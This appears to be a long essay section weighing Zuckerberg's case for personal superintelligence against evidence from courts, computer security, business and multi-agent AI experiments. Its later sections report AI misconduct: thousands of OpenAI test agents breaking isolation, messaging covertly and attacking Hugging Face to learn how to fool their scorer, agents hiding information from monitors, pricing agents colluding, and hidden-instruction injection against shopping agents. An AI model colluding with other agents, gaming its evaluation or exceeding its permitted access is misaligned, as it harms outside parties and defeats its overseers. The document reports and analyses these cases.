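Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, made a similar objection to Zuckerberg's essay on the day it appeared. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a survey of reactions written with help from Claude, Goertzel agreed with the essay's stated goal but argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance control over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta is distributing access but keeping the power, an arrangement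 he called "home ownership in a company town".

People with equally good AI agents may still depend on the company that supplies those agents. Two people who sue each other with the help of Meta's agents may be evenly matched, but if they both sue Meta, they rely on their opponent for legal help. Goertzel also pointed out that "everyone" has exceptions, including export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

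Zuckerberg can reply that he also wants several leading laboratories and open models, so nobody has to depend on Meta. This answers part of the objection, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home no longer depends on Meta, and a business unhappy with one supplier can choose another. But many of the billions of people Meta hopes to reach with a free service can't afford a computer powerful enough to run a good model. They are the most likely to remain dependent on Meta, and they also most need help against powerful opponents.

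### Ways to give users more control

Running a model on their own computer gives users the most independence, and it is becoming more practical. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay.

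When OpenAI's systems broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model's independence was useful because OpenAI could not have switched it off. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, thought this was overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can.

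Local models have other limits. Being a year behind the best models may not matter in a dispute over a deposit, but it could decide a contest between hackers. A downloaded model also carries its developer's biases, and few users could detect them. If the developer stops releasing new models, users can keep the one they have but can't improve it.

Portability would help people who stay with hosted services by letting them take their history and settings to another supplier. Suppose a new agent would be worth $5 a month more to someone, but teaching it what the old one knows would take 20 hours. If they value their time at $15 an hour, switching costs them $300, which takes five years to recover. If their history transfers automatically and setup takes one hour, they recover the cost in three months. European law already entitles people to a portable copy of much of the personal data they have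 provided, but it may not cover an agent's own conclusions about them, which might be more valuable.

Business software offers some evidence that people like being able to switch between AI models. Tully and colleagues say that Cursor, a programming tool, succeeded partly because it let developers use new models from different companies as soon as they appeared. GitHub Copilot had started earlier and had Microsoft's backing, but it limited users to models from Microsoft's partners.

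Even people who can take their history with them may be unable to leave a service if everyone they deal with still uses it. Interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together, addresses this. Email, for example, lets people write to each other whichever provider they use. In Krier's factory example, the 10,000 residents would probably have agents from several companies. If the largest company's agents bargained only with one another, residents with other companies' agents would be left out of the coalition and would have a reason to switch to the largest company.

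Open connections can let in fraudulent agents, so suppliers will sometimes have good reason to refuse them. But the largest supplier benefits from refusing whether or not the danger is real, so somebody independent has to judge its reasons. A law requiring connections and portable histories would be a milder version of the mandatory diffusion that Buterin favours. Such a law seems one of the more promising remedies, because it would help people who can't run their own models without requiring them to give up the best ones.

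If independent engineers could confirm that Meta can't read conversations in its private modes, a union could plan a strike against Meta on Meta's own service. Meta could still raise the price or change how its agent behaves. Privacy also makes some abuse, such as planning an attack, harder to catch. Outside researchers would have to test the agent's loyalty through their own conversations with it, and it might behave differently with real users.

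Zuckerberg proposes board oversight and encourages other companies to adopt it, but this protects users less. Directors might stop a reckless release that would also hurt the company. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Even directors he couldn't remove would answer to shareholders, who may profit from a change that makes agents less loyal to users or harder to leave.

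## Field evidence from courts, computer security and business

Millions of people already use AI in lawsuits, computer security and business, the settings of Zuckerberg's three thought experiments. Today's AI is much weaker than the superintelligence he has in mind, but it is cheap and easy to get, so what people have done with it partly tests his predictions. Courts provide the best evidence because clerks record who filed each case, whether they had a lawyer and how it ended.

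### People who sue without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which somebody represented themselves stayed near 11% for nearly two decades before ChatGPT, began to rise in 2023, and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports a further 29,323 for 2026 by May.

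Almost all of the growth came from people bringing cases. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. But many of the people a free AI lawyer might help most are defendants, such as tenants facing eviction or borrowers sued by debt collectors. Their cases are mostly in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation.

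Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared how often prisoners and people outside prison represented themselves in court. Chatbots reached the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare districts with and without them. But most prisoners can't freely use a chatbot, and the same judges and clerks handle their cases. Between 2022 and 2025, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the rate among prisoners, or by 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because about nine in ten prisoners already had no lawyer, so their rate could not have risen much further.

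The kinds of cases in which more people went without a lawyer also suggest that AI contributed to the rise. Among civil rights plaintiffs, who have to write a persuasive account of what happened to them, the share without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%. The share barely changed in intellectual property cases, which require more specialised knowledge. The number of claims also did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear.

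Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they relied on did not test Pangram on legal writing, and that such detectors tend to flag writing by people who learned English as a second language. This is a good reason not to use Pangram against a particular litigant, but it is a weaker explanation for the increase, since Pangram flagged almost none of the older complaints.

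Lawyers also use AI, though apparently less than people who represent themselves. According to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*, Stanford researchers estimated that AI helped write 72% of self-represented complaints and 34% of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara County in 2026, although different detectors gave very different results. The weaker side may therefore be adopting AI faster, at least for drafting.

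Some of the new plaintiffs are using the courts as Zuckerberg hopes, to make a powerful institution do its job. In Vermont's federal court, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI Justice Gap Solution* traces nearly all of the increase to people asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their long-delayed applications. Guides on Reddit advised them to draft the complaint with Microsoft's chatbot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and file in Vermont because its court had a reputation for speed. The applicants didn't need to form an organisation, because once one person had worked out the method, others could copy it for their own benefit. This avoids the free riding that Olson described.

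### Whether they win

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, before AI tools were common, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy compared how cases ended before and after AI became widely available, counting only those that ended within 180 days so that recent cases had the same time to finish as older ones.

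| How self-represented cases ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The two sides settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The combined share of dismissals and losses fell from about 79% to 76%, whereas it should have risen if AI had mainly encouraged people with hopeless cases. Because there were more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement.

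But a settlement doesn't prove that the plaintiff had a good case. If answering a worthless claim would cost a small company $5,000 in legal fees, the company would save money by paying the plaintiff $3,000 to drop it. AI makes such claims cheaper to bring, so part of the increase in settlements may have come from people who were wrong on the merits.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints from people representing themselves on vocabulary and sentence patterns, and flagged those that resembled AI writing. Flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the others. But among cases that had ended and where the plaintiff hadn't used a standard court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest.

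This result is fairly consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes hardly changed, because the flagged complaints were only about 18% of those Cohen-Sasson compared. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among 18% of cases raises the overall rate by about 1.3 points, which would be hard to notice in Shah and Levy's figures.

The dismissal rate could also be higher because people may now use AI to file weak claims that they wouldn't have filed in 2019. That would raise the rate even if AI improved every complaint it was used for. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in his data before, compared with 70% of the others. Too few cases reached a judgment to tell whether AI affects the chance of winning. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won about 3 of 47 judgments, and the others won about 28 of 333.

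The new plaintiffs don't appear to be mostly the poorest people. Federal courts waive the $405 filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. AI may have mostly helped people who could afford the fee but not a lawyer. That would still be an improvement, but it would leave out some of the people with the least power.

Court records could also miss the largest benefit. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps $500 deposits from 100 tenants a year. If two of them sue and win, he still keeps $49,000 in deposits. If 60 would sue and win, and each case cost him $400 in time and fees, he would keep $20,000 in deposits but spend $24,000 on the cases. He would be better off returning the deposits, and then nobody would need to sue. Court filings wouldn't show deposits returned for this reason, so detecting the benefit would require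 surveys of tenants and landlords.

In complicated cases, people without lawyers have made much less progress. Shah and Levy found that the share of people representing themselves rose sharply in types of cases where this was already common before AI, but barely moved in areas such as patents and insurance. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best AI system fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of complex legal work, although an earlier model had met about 83% of the individual requirements. Small mistakes add up, so a system with an independent 83% chance of getting each of eight steps right gets all eight right only 23% of the time. A client who can pay a lawyer to catch the errors has a large advantage over one who can't.

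Much stronger AI might remove that advantage by making no errors worth catching. It might also find so many more arguments to pursue that the side with more compute gains a new advantage. We can't tell from present cases which effect would be larger.

### More filings on both sides

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly's reply to Zuckerberg's essay, predicted that AI lawyers could produce "automated attrition", raising the cost of a fight without changing who wins it. The contest model used earlier implies a similar risk, and the federal records partly fit it. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, the average number of docket entries, which include motions, replies and orders, rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in spring 2025. In cases where both sides had lawyers, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

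So both groups are filing more documents, but this doesn't show that they are responding to each other. Most of the second group's cases are between two parties with lawyers, and those lawyers may be filing more because drafting has become easier. More filings also may not raise costs for the person who files them.

A litigant who uses AI can create work and legal bills for the other side. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes Judge Wilson, a Washington state judge, who used to see one or two motions from a litigant without a lawyer and says that these litigants now "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". The other side has to read them all. In Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, lawyers say that floods of AI-written motions have raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. These are anecdotes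 from lawyers on the receiving end, but they describe a real power to burden an opponent, whether a small business or a large one, that depends little on who is right.

A few people may account for much of this burden. Some states keep lists of vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly file meritless or harassing lawsuits. Law360 reports that California had added more than twice as many people to its list in 2026 as in all of 2022, and that additions in Texas had nearly tripled.

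Invented citations add to the work, because somebody has to look up each case to discover that it doesn't exist. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) cites a law professor's count of at least 1,000 incidents in which lawyers submitted briefs with fabricated citations in federal courts. In one California case, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm filed several motions citing cases that didn't exist. The penalty was one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

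Judges disagree about whether AI has helped overall. James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., told Law360 that complaints from people without lawyers had become somewhat more coherent, and that he had seen invented citations only from lawyers. Renée Marie Bumb, the chief federal judge in New Jersey, said filings there by people without lawyers rose more than 80% in the first 11 months of 2026 compared with 2024, while the number of judges and staff stayed the same. Wendy Beetlestone, a chief judge in Pennsylvania, described AI-written replies that explain why the court should dismiss the filer's own case.

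Zuckerberg expects AI lawyers to make justice more efficient as well as fairer. So far, self-represented cases are taking about as long as they did before the pandemic, so the courts have handled the extra filings but haven't become faster. This may not last, because by mid-2025 the total number of docket entries made in the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and Shah and Levy note that current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

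Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warned that people could gain access to justice but that courts could then deliver less of it. If cases start to take longer, the delay will favour whoever already has the disputed money, such as the landlord in a deposit case. Besides limiting motions, courts could ask for a short statement of facts. Judge Wilson says that a two- or three-page story would help her more than pages of irrelevant law. The plaintiffs have emerged spontaneously, but legislatures and judges still have to provide enough capacity to hear them.

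### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Computer security has no public record like a court docket, because companies often hide break-ins and nobody can count the attacks that timely repairs prevented. The evidence comes mostly from competitions and individual cases, which show what AI can do for defenders better than they show whether defenders are winning.

One of the better tests was a two-year competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Competitors built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 (86%) of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, so a small software project could use the same tools as a bank. But no attackers were racing to find the same flaws, and the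 organisers checked the repairs, which someone else would have to do outside the competition.

For much of the world's software, that somebody is a volunteer. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent him a long list of possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. But so many people sent worthless AI-written reports that curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg had the same difficulty as the judges, because AI made reports much easier to write but helped him less in deciding which ones deserved his attention.

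A software fix also doesn't protect a computer until somebody installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many defenders had not installed the fix or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported.

AI could make this problem worse before it makes it better. Suppose a clinic's only technician can test and install 30 fixes a month, and 25 arrive. If AI doubles the number of flaws researchers find, 50 fixes arrive each month, and after a year 240 are waiting to be installed. Attackers can also learn from each published fix that older versions have a flaw. The spike in disclosures that Epoch AI reported after the release of Mythos therefore helps organisations that update quickly but may harm those that don't.

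Slow updating also limits how much defenders gain from getting the strongest models early. Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, so a customer who installs updates within a few weeks gets most of the benefit, while a clinic that takes a year gets almost none. Automatic updates would probably help small organisations more than better models would, although a hospital may need to test an update before installing it on life-support equipment.

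Zuckerberg's example of successful defence, in Meta's essay, is Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model in July 2026 to respond to an attack that had already succeeded. But Hugging Face specialises in AI and has engineers who can run such a model in an emergency. The example would be much stronger evidence for broad distribution if a dentist's office or a town council had done the same, or if the model had kept the intruders out.

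More capable AI might rewrite most software and eliminate whole classes of flaws, as Zuckerberg expects. Current tools don't show whether this will happen, because they mostly repair programs one flaw at a time. Even if it did, some hospitals would still have scanners whose makers no longer exist, and their owners would have to pay to replace them.

### Businesses with the same tools

Zuckerberg's third prediction is that if everyone has superintelligence, more people will create new things and the gains will spread. In a regular Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The survey can show that access is spreading, but it provides little information about which firms gain from it, because it counts a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot in the same way as a bank that has automated half its paperwork.

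Software is a good place to look for new products, since AI is particularly good at writing code. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the top of that range, a team that used to make 100 changes for every ten releases would make 280 changes for 13 releases, or about 22 per release instead of ten. Making a program has become much easier than getting people to use it, although some of the extra work may have improved existing products in ways that downloads don't measure.

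A newcomer who can now build an app in a weekend competes with thousands of others who can do the same. Established companies already have customers, a known name and a place in the app store's rankings. If customers' attention becomes the scarce resource, cheaper production could strengthen the established companies.

The number of new businesses doesn't yet answer the question either. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start businesses in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021. That increase came before ChatGPT, so the fact that applications have stayed high isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. An application also may never lead to a business with customers or employees.

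An experiment in Kenya gives more direct evidence about who gains. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) describes a trial with 640 small-business owners, some randomly given an AI adviser through WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profits, but the same adviser widened the gap between owners. Those who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15–20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly did about 8–10% worse.

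The researchers attributed this to the struggling owners having asked for help with harder problems. Shah and Levy note that other experiments, in jobs such as customer service and writing, have often found that the least skilled workers gain most. The results may differ because an employer has already chosen the task and can see whether the result is good, whereas a business owner has to choose which advice to follow. The Kenyan owners used GPT-4, and a better model might withhold bad advice or detect when it had misunderstood the business. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about how people use imperfect AI than about superintelligence.

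Law firms provide some evidence of how gains vary by firm size. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest American firms grew 13% in 2025, but billed hours rose only 0.1% at the 50 of those firms in a separate sample. Midsize firms' hours grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were over $1,000 an hour in the top group and about $600 elsewhere, so clients had good reason to move simpler work to cheaper firms.

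A simple example shows how the most expensive firms could raise their prices while cheaper rivals were improving. Suppose a top firm has 100 clients, of whom 60 would pay up to $1,000 an hour and 40 would pay up to $700. If each buys one hour and we ignore the firm's costs, it charges $700, because it earns $70,000 at that price and only $60,000 if it charges $1,000 and loses the 40. Now AI helps a cheaper firm win 20 of those 40 clients. The top firm would earn only $56,000 at $700, so it raises its price to $1,000. Better competition has helped the clients who could switch but raised the price for the 60 who felt they couldn't.

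This happens only if the clients who can switch are the ones who care most about price, and the data can't show how much of the actual increase this explains. Clients were moving work to cheaper firms long before ChatGPT, and the top firms may have had more valuable work in 2025. Cheaper firms seem to be making better use of AI. Among 41 firms with financial data, those whose junior lawyers rated them highest for using AI earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the lowest-rated group. That is encouraging for clients of ordinary means, although employees' ratings may reflect enthusiasm as much as results.

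All of these businesses still need people to judge the AI's work and win customers' trust, which is partly why skill and reputation matter so much in the results. If AI could do both, differences in ability among the Kenyan owners might stop mattering, and a midsize law firm might match the best one. The remaining differences would be in what each business owned, such as compute, data, buildings and cash to survive a bad year, and smaller firms would start with less of each.

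## Experiments and incidents with many AI agents

In most of these cases, a person still decided what to do with the AI's work. Zuckerberg expects agents to handle much more on their own, and he wants agents with different goals to check one another. This would protect people only if each agent kept working for its own user when it dealt with other agents. Researchers have tested this by having agents bargain, set prices and argue. OpenAI also tested it unintentionally in July 2026, when a large group of its agents found a way to communicate.

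### Whether AIs would check one another

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on technology and cooperation, makes one of the fuller arguments that checks and balances would emerge. It treats civilisation as a kind of superintelligence because civilisation combines the knowledge of many people and institutions with different goals. The institute would let AIs join this arrangement instead of replacing it with one dominant AI. An AI that was a small player among many would need the others' cooperation to achieve its goals, so it would have a reason to uphold the rules that made cooperation possible.

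The institute takes the United States Constitution as its model because the Constitution gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another. This slows government, but the institute thinks preventing the worst outcomes is worth some lost efficiency. It also worries that a government might attack a rival that seemed about to build a dominant AI, even if no such AI was possible. The chapter therefore argues well for having many AIs, but its argument relies on a framework of rules that somebody has to build.

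Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that playing AIs off against one another would stop working once they became capable enough. They might be able to read one another's code and know whether the others would keep a promise. AIs with different goals could then divide up what they wanted and leave people out of the deal. Constitutional checks work partly because officials find it hard to collude. A president and a judge can make a secret bargain, but neither can be sure the other will honour it.

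The institute's chapter describes an experiment in which AIs communicated without people noticing. Researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, and said it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out the bad news from this remark and gave investment advice based on it.

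Eric Drexler, an engineer who suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control other AI systems, thinks people can design arrangements of AI systems that prevent collusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed having different kinds of AI criticise one another's work, giving each only the information it needs and no memory of earlier tasks. A single honest critic could then expose a plot. But adding critics helps little if they all tend to make the same choice, and they might persuade one another to stay silent.

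### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Agents can also fail their users without colluding, by being worse at bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its user's budget.

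Three weaker models got worse deals from DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, than DeepSeek-R1 got from a copy of itself. They paid about 1–2% more as buyers and received about 7–14% less as sellers.

Those percentages are differences in price, so the effect on a seller's profit could be much larger. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $17,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000. If a weak agent gets 7% less, the price falls to $18,600 and the dealer's profit falls from $3,000 to $1,600.

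A better model also helped sellers more than buyers. Changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Upgrading both sides could leave buyers worse off. DeepSeek-R1 got a discount of about 17% from a GPT-3.5 seller, and GPT-3.5 would probably have got only a few points less from the same seller. When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the discount was about 6%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from slightly different sets of deals, but it suggests that giving both sides the same upgrade can move money from one to the other.

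Some weaker agents also ignored their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, overspent about 12% of the time, and GPT-3.5 about 6%. Overspending was more common when the budget was low, so it would do the most harm to people with the least money. Agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and some told the seller their limit and then paid more than the retail price. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the gap between stronger and weaker bargainers may last longer, because sellers will also get newer models.

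Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

For research, Anthropic also ran three copies of the market. In two of the four markets, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost buyers and sellers roughly 12–13% of a typical price. In one market, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and in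 another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People mostly didn't notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have preferred Opus's about one time in six.

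This is a reason to doubt that users will abandon bad agents. These people could compare different agents' results, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help either, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

The participants were colleagues trading cheap belongings, and nobody was trying to exploit the agents. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that agents can represent different people, because the agents bargained against one another instead of splitting the difference, even though all of them were Claude models.

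### Markets that reward speed and tricks

Businesses will have more reason than colleagues to exploit a customer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer benefited only if the business provided everything they had asked for, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, so their agent had to ask about more than the price.

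When given the three businesses that most closely matched each request, the best models got customers nearly as much benefit as possible. Even with an ordinary search, they did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing whether it had the right facilities. An agent can ask five restaurants about parking in seconds, whereas a person might not want to ring them all.

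The agents were much worse at comparing offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after two. If most agents take the first offer, the more expensive restaurant gets most of the customers and has little reason to cut its price. A marketplace's owner, if willing, could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together.

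Customers also did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from, so more choice helps customers only if their agents can choose well. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with its reasoning limited), and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, spreading fear about competitors, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used hidden instructions. Both open models can run on a good personal computer, which gives users the most control over them, but in this experiment users who relied on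 them would have been easier to cheat.

### When sellers' agents stop competing

Customers rely on sellers to undercut one another, and better agents may weaken that check. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over hundreds of rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but didn't ask them to cooperate or let them message each other. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went.

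An example shows how this can happen without an agreement. Two shops each pay $6 for an item and sell it for $10. They split 100 customers a day evenly, so each earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all 100 customers and earns $300 a day until the other matches it. After that, each earns $150 a day.

| How long the other shop takes to respond | Extra profit from cutting the price | Time until later losses cancel it |
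|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $1,000 | 20 days |
| 1 day | $100 | 2 days |
| 1 hour | About $4 | 2 hours |

A shop can be tempted to cut its price if its competitor responds slowly. But when both shops have agents that watch prices all day, neither gains much from a cut, so both may keep charging $10. Giving both shops the same tool would normally make competition fairer, but here it removes their reason to compete on price.

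Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, which began using pricing software before today's chatbots existed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both adopted the software. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

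Later experiments have let language models communicate with each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that sellers' agents colluded more when they could message each other, though this varied between models. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulated vending-machine competition in which Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this is better evidence of what an agent may do under a careless instruction than of what it would do for an ordinary shop.

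Competition authorities can punish firms for agreeing to fix prices, and messages between agents would be useful evidence. But American law generally allows firms to match each other's prices without an agreement, so a court may not be able to do much about the two shops.

Customers' agents could also bargain as a group. Suppose agents for 30 of the 100 customers, 15 from each shop, privately offer all their business to whichever shop charges them $9. A shop that accepts still sells to its 35 other customers at $10 and now sells to all 30 at $9, so its profit rises from $200 to $230. The other shop can't easily match the discount because it can't see it. This is a small example of what Galbraith called countervailing power, and customers outside the group can't free ride because only members get the discount. The strategy works only if customers' agents can find one another and keep the offer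 private.

### Persuasion with AI on both sides

Agents that influence voters could matter more than agents that save them a few dollars. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study compared AI with people, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides of a campaign use AI.

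In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard opposing arguments, the stronger one influenced them more, even if they heard the weaker one more often. This gives some reason to hope that if AI helps both sides make their best case, people will end up closer to the position with better reasons behind it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately after hearing AIs argue opposing sides. People had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read, and two AIs that could read it each argued for a different answer. People chose correctly 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without it. But the experiment's rules helped them by ensuring that everyone heard both sides and by having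 a program mark which quotations really came from the story.

Opposing political campaigns rarely reach the same number of voters. Suppose a conversation with a canvasser wins over two voters in every 100, and a conversation with an AI wins over six. One party reaches 60% of voters and the other reaches 20%. With canvassers, the larger campaign gains a net 0.8 percentage points of the vote (2% of the 40-point difference in reach). If both parties use AI, it gains 2.4 points. AI is equally persuasive for both parties, but it triples the advantage of the one that reaches more people. If AI becomes cheap enough for both parties to reach everyone who is willing to talk, the effects may cancel out.

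Competition could also make both sides less honest. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A party that insisted on accuracy might therefore lose votes to one that didn't. A voter's own agent could check the claims if the voter asks it to and the company behind it doesn't favour either side.

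### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

These experiments used small groups of agents, or gave them a fixed set of things to do. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents, and nobody had planned for them to meet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take a cybersecurity test and had meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

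The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, where they sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

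According to Wijk and colleagues, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they expected the research to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were running out of time on their own tasks and pressed them to try risky experiments for the group. Some agreed, although this could make them fail. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and score, but this didn't make them act independently.

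The group developed some checks of its own. Agents used words such as "hold", "stop" and "veto" to keep others from damaging shared tools, and sometimes came into conflict. But these checks protected the group's work, and nobody on the board represented Hugging Face. Checks can emerge among agents without protecting anyone outside the group, much as political competition in eighteenth-century Britain did little for people who couldn't vote.

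At least one agent refused to take part, and Wijk and colleagues quote its reasoning that the activity was malicious. Its refusal didn't stop the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the attack, counts at least 20 agents that questioned whether they should join in this or other cheating, and three that considered warning a person. It reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn anyone.

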